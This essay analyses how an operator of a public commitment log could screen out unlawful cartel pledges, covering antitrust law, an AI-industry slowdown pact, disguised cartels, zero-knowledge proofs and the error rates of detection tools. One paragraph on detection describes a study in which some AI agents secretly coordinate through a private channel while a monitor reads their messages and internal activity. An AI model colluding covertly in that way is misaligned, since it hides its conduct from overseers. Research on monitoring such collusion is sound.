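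An operator could avoid some of these judgments by relying on official documents. American exporters can get a government certificate that protects specified joint export activities. Companies can also describe a planned collaboration to the US Department of Justice and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this procedure for AI companies. The operator would then only have to check that the document is genuine and covers the promise. This could work for a joint venture that takes a year to plan, but getting a document would take too long for an order of flour due on Friday.

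### A promise to slow down AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most powerful models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. A model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass specific safety tests before its developer could continue. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training.

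Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, says they wanted a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

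A performance log would suit this kind of promise rather well. Companies could log a promise to limit training, outside evaluators could report whether they kept it, and customers and governments could react to a breach. But the promise fails the two-part test because rivals would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

Antitrust specialists disagree about whether such a promise would be legal. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a bare agreement to restrict output. The firm says a court would see "we will collectively slow capability development" very differently from joint safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Felstead (2026) had warned in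 June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

Officials have mostly said no antitrust exemption is needed. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said the combination of new regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an unlawful agreement. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a restraint on competition.

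Software won't settle whether a promise is lawful, but it could separate the easy cases from the hard ones. US agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, so a log could accept a promise to tell rivals about a security flaw within a day. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A promise to delay a model should therefore go to a human reviewer.

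### Whose law applies

American law lets exporters fix prices for foreign customers if this doesn't harm competition in the United States, but authorities in the customers' countries may prohibit it. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), the EU's Court of Justice held that European competition law applied to foreign producers that had fixed the prices they charged in Europe. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that US law exempted. If two mills in Kansas promised each other to charge Italian bakeries $10 a sack, their pledge could be lawful in Kansas but unlawful in Italy.

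Laws also differ on promises between firms that don't compete, such as a shop's promise to a mill not to sell the mill's flour below a certain price. The European Commission fined electronics makers, including Asus and Philips, more than €110 million for pressing online retailers to keep prices up, according to a Mondaq briefing on pricing algorithms. American federal courts have judged such agreements by their effects since 2007, but the law firm Steptoe notes that several states still treat them as illegal regardless of their effects. Choosing "American law" for the log therefore wouldn't settle whether the shop's promise is lawful.

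The self-employed drivers' pledge raises a similar problem. It would probably be illegal in the United States, but the European Commission said in 2022 that it will generally not act against collective agreements by people who work alone and face much stronger customers.

Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that recent American rulings on pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data, while EU enforcers can act against coordinated behaviour without proving a formal agreement. This difference matters less for a promise that both parties have signed, because it is an agreement under either system.

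Competition authorities generally act when a cartel affects customers in their territory. An operator could follow the same principle by asking competitors to state where the affected customers are, then applying the law of those countries. If those laws differed, it could attach a ruling for each country to the promise. An Italian bakery's agent would then ignore a breach of the Kansas mills' pledge, while a Kansas lender's agent might count it. Refusing every promise that any country prohibits would be simpler, but a government could then protect a state-owned mill by keeping its rivals' promises out of the log everywhere.

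A screen that refuses only a short list of promises avoids most of these conflicts. Competition laws around the world prohibit rivals from fixing domestic prices or rigging bids, but they differ much more on exports, distribution and labour.

### Hiding a pledge in ordinary trade

Producers of citric acid and of lysine, an additive for animal feed, ran worldwide cartels in the early 1990s. Each cartel gave its members shares of sales. A company that sold more than its share in a year was supposed to buy from one that had sold less.

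Two mills could do the same. Suppose each is meant to sell 10,000 sacks a year at $10, and flour costs $6 a sack to produce. The northern mill sells 11,000 sacks and the southern mill 9,000. In January, the northern mill buys 1,000 sacks from the southern one at $10, so it earns nothing on its extra sales. Each mill makes $40,000, as if they had kept to their shares, and neither has much reason to win customers from the other.

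The log would contain only a promise to buy 1,000 sacks at the market price. That passes the two-part test because it concerns a sale between the mills themselves. Checking whether the price is fair, as the Supreme Court did with the onions in *Kelly*, doesn't help either, since everyone pays $10. A reviewer might notice that the mills trade every January and that the buyer is always the one with higher sales. But mills also buy flour from each other when a machine breaks. If the northern mill refused to buy, it would get a breach mark, and the log would be enforcing the kind of compensation scheme that seems to help cartels survive.

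Cartels have disguised their results as well as their paperwork. Seventeen firms rigged nearly all road-building contracts in the Swiss canton of Ticino from 1999 to 2005, under a written agreement of thirteen articles. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) describes how the firms met every week to choose who would win each contract. They mostly favoured a firm that was close to the site or had little other work. Such a firm would probably have had the lowest costs anyway. The others submitted higher bids, which they had to be able to justify with the official tender documents.

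Imhof and Huber's team applied two standard tests for collusion to 103 pairs of firms from the cartel. The first, which checks whether two firms' bids still move together after allowing for their costs, missed 83% of the pairs. The second, which checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way, missed 67%. After the cartel ended, the second test flagged 14 of 26 pairs, or 54%, compared with 33% during the cartel. The later sample is small, but an operator could hardly use that test to accuse anyone.

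The Ticino firms also bid jointly for some contracts, which was allowed. Joint bids made up 180 of 1,060 bids during the cartel and 42 of 229 afterwards, about the same share, so many of them apparently had a reason other than the cartel. A screen that refused every joint bid would have refused those too.

A software setting can also carry out a pledge. The Mondaq briefing describes two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon's UK site who agreed not to undercut each other and set their pricing software to undercut everyone else. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by email about the "ignore list", and those emails made the agreement explicit. A log might record the same pledge as "exclude seller 4471 from automatic repricing", and an attester could check the setting without understanding its purpose.

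Firms might divide a market without making any promise that a screen could check. Steptoe suggests that competing firms could all use an AI tool that steers each of them away from areas where its rivals are strong. They might then end up with separate territories.

### What a screen can check behind a hash

If the log stores only a hash, the operator may be able to tell whether the parties sell the same product, but not what they promised, so it can apply only the first half of the two-part test.

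Zero-knowledge proofs can reveal a little more. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) uses one to carry out a contract whose terms stay hidden. The buyer and seller turn the contract into a program and sign its hash. They combine the hash with a secret number, hash the combination, and record the result on a blockchain along with the contract's total value. Later, an evaluator supplies data such as the number of sacks delivered. A protected part of a computer chip runs the program on the data and produces a score between 0 and 1. The proof links that score to a signed contract on the blockchain without revealing the contract. If the contract is worth $400 and 36 of 40 sacks arrive, the score might be 0.9, and the seller would get $360.

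No step in this proof checks whether the contract is lawful. The northern and southern mills could write their territorial pledge as a program that returns 1 if no northern truck crosses the river and 0 if one does.

An operator could demand further proofs before it accepted a hash. The table gives some invented examples.

| What a proof could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|
| The hidden text is the standard delivery form, with only numbers and dates filled in | Whether the numbers have a private meaning |
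| Government registers list the parties under different trades | Whether a firm also does business outside its registered trade |
| The price is within 10% of a published flour price | Why the parties are trading |
| The document has no clause about territories | Whether the parties have a second agreement |

Proofs like these would keep out a cartel pledge written in plain words, even if the operator never saw the text. But two mills could still agree privately that a delivery of fourteen sacks means staying out of district 14, because a proof covers only the document they submit.

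### How accurate detection tools are

Nobody seems to have measured how well software can recognise cartel pledges among logged commitments. The closest evidence comes from tools that look for cartels in bids. In a 2025 study, Imhof and colleagues trained one on rigged and competitive tenders from several countries. Rigged bids tend to be closer together than competitive ones. The tool also linked tenders with similar bidders, so that suspicious bids in one tender raised suspicion about the others. To see whether it would work in a new market, the researchers trained it on all but one market, then tested it on the one left out.

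The screen classified an average of 91% of tenders correctly across eight Swiss and Japanese markets. Adding Brazil, Finland and Sweden lowered the average to 84%. These figures are probably a little too high, because they come from the best of more than thirty settings, apparently chosen by their results on the same markets. Across those settings, the average for the eight markets ranged from 79% to 91%.

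The tool's errors varied much more than the averages suggest. In Finland, it missed 29 of 161 rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 98 of 310 competitive ones. In the largest Swiss market, it wrongly flagged only 3 of 302 but missed 92 of 490. An operator using it in a new industry wouldn't know which error rates to expect.

*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) reports 89% accuracy when its tool combined signals from two linked electricity markets. But the test data included only cartel participants, which made the task easier than picking them out from everyone else.

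All these tools need bids or prices. The northern and southern mills promised to stay out of each other's auctions, and the 2025 tender study notes that such a cartel would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect from the bids.

A different kind of tool tries to detect collusion in what AI agents write. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a group of agents discusses a choice in public for four rounds and then votes, while some of them secretly coordinate through a private channel. The monitor sees the public messages and each model's internal activity as it writes them. A log's operator would rarely have that much access, because the agents belong to its customers. The study sets the alarm to go off in at most 1% of honest discussions, or 0.1% where there are enough of them to measure such a low rate. An operator that handles thousands of lawful promises would need limits that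 strict.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a log receives 10,000 promises, of which 50 are unlawful, and a screen catches 90% of the unlawful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It flags 45 unlawful promises and 199 of the 9,950 lawful ones, so only 45 of its 244 flags, or about 18%, are correct.

Lawful promises are so much more common than cartel pledges that the small share the screen wrongly flags outnumbers the pledges, even though the screen isn't especially bad. The next table applies the error rates from three of the markets in the 2025 tender study to the same 10,000 commitments. These are only illustrations, because a screen that reads promises might do better or worse than a tool that reads bids.

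| Error rates taken from | Unlawful promises caught | Lawful promises wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented screen | 45 of 50 | 199 | 18% |
| Largest Swiss market | 41 of 50 | 99 | 29% |
| Finland | 41 of 50 | 3,145 | 1.3% |
| Brazil | 25 of 50 | 2,195 | 1.1% |

If the invented screen wrongly flagged only 0.1% of lawful promises and still caught 45 unlawful ones, about 82% of its flags would be right. But a stricter screen usually misses more unlawful promises. Confirming such a low error rate would also be hard. A screen that made no mistakes on 310 lawful promises, the number of competitive tenders in the Finnish data, could still have a true error rate of almost 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 lawful promises without a mistake.

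Checking only promises between competitors would help more. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 commitments are between sellers of the same product, and these include all 50 unlawful ones. If the screen still flagged 2% of the lawful promises, it would flag five of them, and 90% of its flags would be right. Lawful promises between competitors are harder to judge, so 20% might be more realistic. The screen would then flag 50 lawful promises, and 47% of its flags would be right. This approach would miss mills that made their promises through a haulier or another intermediary.

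### What mistakes cost, and what a reviewer changes

If the log rejected every promise that the invented screen flagged, it would reject more than four lawful promises for every cartel pledge. These mistakes would affect some mills more than others. Small mills that bid jointly for army contracts might have promises rejected repeatedly, while a mill that only sells to bakeries would hardly be affected.

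A cartel can do much more harm than a refusal, though. Imhof and colleagues estimate that the Ticino cartel raised prices by at least 45%, which means public buyers overpaid by about CHF 77 million on CHF 248 million of rigged contracts. Preventing one such cartel would justify refusing to log quite a few joint bids, especially since the firms could still sign an ordinary contract. But refusing to log the cartel's pledge might not have prevented this cartel, which didn't need a log.

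A human reviewer would greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose someone checks all 244 flags, recognises 90% of the cartel pledges among them and clears 95% of the lawful promises. This would keep about 40 cartel pledges and 10 lawful promises out of the log, so about 80% of refusals would be right. But the number of cartel pledges that got through would rise from five to nine or ten. If each check cost $50, the reviews would cost $12,200, or $1.22 for each of the 10,000 commitments.

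Four out of five flagged promises would still be lawful, and their parties would have to wait for the reviewer. The operator could let flagged promises count provisionally unless they were bare agreements on price. It would also have to watch for reviewers who get used to clearing flags because so many are false alarms. It could check whether they were still reading carefully by mixing in some known cartel pledges.

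On these numbers, the operator would catch 81% of cartel pledges. A 37.5% chance of being caught is enough to make the mills' territorial pledge fail if the operator strikes their marks at once, but that threshold applies to each cartel's own chance of being caught. A cartel that hides its pledge in January flour sales might have almost no chance of being caught, however well the screen does on average. Screening would mostly stop careless cartels, new ones, and those whose members don't trust each other enough to agree on a disguise.

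### If the cartel keeps its own log

Mills whose pledge is barred from the public log could set up a private log, but they would lose the bakeries and lenders whose readership made the public log useful to them. A mark in the private log would therefore add nothing to the northern mill's losses. Its loss from breaking the territorial pledge would fall back to the 20 from retaliation, less than the 30 it would gain, so it would break the pledge.

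The mills could ask bakeries to read their log, but a bakery would have little reason to unless the log contained delivery records. If it did, and enough bakeries relied on it, the mills would be running a public log, and customers and competition authorities could ask what else was in it.

They could also share the private log with other cartels and agree to punish anyone who broke any pledge. That would work only if the members did business with each other, and each new member would be one more firm that could confess to the authorities. If each firm had a 2% chance of confessing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one confessed that year would be about 4% for two firms and 33% for twenty.

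A private log could still help with pledges that are hard to monitor. If it held sales data, like the blockchain in Cong and He's model, mills that had agreed on a price could use it to catch secret discounts. They could also keep honest newcomers out of the log.

Some cartels can punish members who break ranks without help from outside customers. Twelve of the Ticino road builders jointly controlled between 60% and 80% of the canton's asphalt, which has to be laid within about an hour and a half of leaving the plant. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply, so keeping a pledge like theirs out of a public log would make little difference to whether members kept it.

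Mills without such a hold over each other could put down deposits. If the northern mill would lose a deposit of 10 as soon as it broke the pledge, and the money earned a normal return in the meantime, the deposit would make up the difference between 20 and 30. Both mills would have to raise the money and trust whoever held it. The payments would also leave evidence, and the southern mill would have a reason to report a false breach if it received the deposit. A mark in the public log requires nothing from the mills until one of them breaks the pledge, so screening would at least force them to use a more burdensome method.

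The mills might also try to use a lawful promise to get the bakeries to punish cheating again. The northern mill could promise in the public log each week to deliver one sack of flour to the southern mill. If northern flour then appeared in southern shops, the southern mill would falsely report that the sack had never arrived. A screen would let this promise through, since it is lawful. But the northern mill could publish the promise and a haulier's receipt without confessing to anything, and the bakeries would have good reason to believe the haulier over a rival mill.
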